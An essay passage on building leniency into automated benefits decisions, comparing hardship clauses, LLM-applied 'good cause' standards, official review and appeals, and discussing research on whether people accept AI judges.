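Suppose 100 people miss the benefits deadline for equally good reasons, and half of them are immigrants. Officials excuse 40 of the 50 locals but only 20 of the 50 immigrants. A program that enforced the deadline strictly would refuse all 100. It would treat everyone equally, but 60 people, including 20 immigrants, would be worse off than under the officials, and the only gain would be the money the agency saved. A rule that accepted those reasons from everyone would pay all 100. In this case, the officials' bias is a better reason to extend leniency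 to everyone than to abolish it.

The argument for strict equality is stronger when there is a fixed amount to share, as with places on a hospital waiting list.

Equal treatment doesn't require ignoring real differences. An official who excuses the hospital patient but refuses someone who forgot has a reason to treat them differently. The official can check that reason by writing it down and asking whether it would also cover a claimant they disliked. Mercy of Seneca's kind can pass this check, but pity for whoever cries at the counter can't. Once officials have written down the same reason often enough, the agency can add it to the rule, and a program can apply it to everyone.

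### Four ways to build in leniency

Designers can leave room for leniency in an automated system in several ways. For example, three people might all file on day 32. One spent the previous week in hospital, one was nursing a dying father, and one forgot. The table shows what would probably happen to each.

| Design | Hospital patient | Son nursing his father | Person who forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
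| Hardship clause for hospital stays | Payment | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Good cause" standard applied by an LLM | Payment | Payment, but less certain | Refusal |
| Official who may only soften the result | Payment after review | Depends on the official | Refusal, unless the official is generous |
| Appeal | Payment, if the patient appeals | Depends on an appeal and on who hears it | Refusal |

A hardship clause is the fairest of these designs in the cases it covers, because a program can apply it to everyone in the same way. Its weakness, which Aristotle identified in laws generally, is that the people who write it can't foresee every case. They thought of illness, for example, but not of someone whose parent is dying.

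A broad standard such as "good cause" covers both, but somebody has to interpret it. An official might interpret it more generously for people he likes. An LLM might give different answers on different days, or lean towards "no" because of how the agency worded the question. The agency could reduce this problem by running each case several times with different wording and sending any case that gets inconsistent answers to a person.

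In the third design, the program applies the deadline and an official reviews every refusal. The official can approve payment but cannot leave a claimant worse off than the rule alone would. A similar limit would have stopped Virginia's judges from offsetting their leniency to low scorers with longer sentences for high scorers. But it would not stop officials from reserving leniency for people like themselves, and legislators might write harsher rules if they expected officials to soften them.

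One-way leniency also makes little sense in a lawsuit, where it would hurt the other side. The official needs enough time to review each case. Reviewing 40 refusals in every 1,000 claims is realistic, but nobody could have properly reviewed the 20,000 letters a week that Robodebt sent.

An appeal puts the burden on the person with the problem. Suppose 40 people miss the deadline, 25 of them for a good reason. If only 10 of those 25 appeal and 8 win, the system still refuses 17 people it should have paid. The hospital patient may be too ill to appeal in time, and many people in Michigan didn't know they needed to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that overworked reviewers may just approve the machine's reasons, and that if they consider each case afresh, the machine's decision is redundant. That second point is too strong for a benefits office, because the program would still save work on the claims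 nobody disputes.

The safest arrangement is probably a hardship clause that covers the common reasons. An official would then review every remaining refusal, with the power only to soften it. People could still appeal if the official got it wrong. This would cost more than using a program alone, and a few people who merely forgot would get paid.

### Would people accept a machine's decision?

Some courts may already be using AI to decide cases, although philosophers still disagree about whether justice requires mercy. The Nation (2026) reports that China's government claims AI decides millions of cases a year. How people react to these decisions therefore matters, partly because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

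Chen and colleagues found that Americans consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and looked for ways to narrow the gap. Participants read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The researchers varied whether the judge was human or an AI, whether the person had a hearing, and whether the decision could be understood. A hearing made the process seem fairer with either kind of judge. Participants rated an AI judge that held a hearing about as fair as a human judge who did not. Making the decision understandable also helped.

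The gap depended more on whether participants thought the judge would be accurate and thorough than on whether they thought the judge understood the person's point of view. This suggests that a lack of empathy was not people's main objection to AI judges. It also suggests that people might accept AI judges with a good record of accuracy, even if they still believed that the machines had no feelings. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of the hearing.

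People sometimes prefer to have a machine decide. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment *Ruled by Robots*, participants earned money and then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute it among them. They chose the algorithm 63% of the time, although they rated people's decisions more favourably. Sentencing is different from dividing up earnings, where nobody has done anything that needs forgiving. Someone who trusts an algorithm to divide money fairly might still want to plead with a person after stealing food.

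A hearing also helps the person only if it can change the outcome. The participants in Chen's study rated descriptions of procedures, so an agency could perhaps improve its ratings by letting people explain themselves to a program that ignored what they said. The program with the 30-day rule could ask every late claimant for an explanation and still decide by the dates alone.
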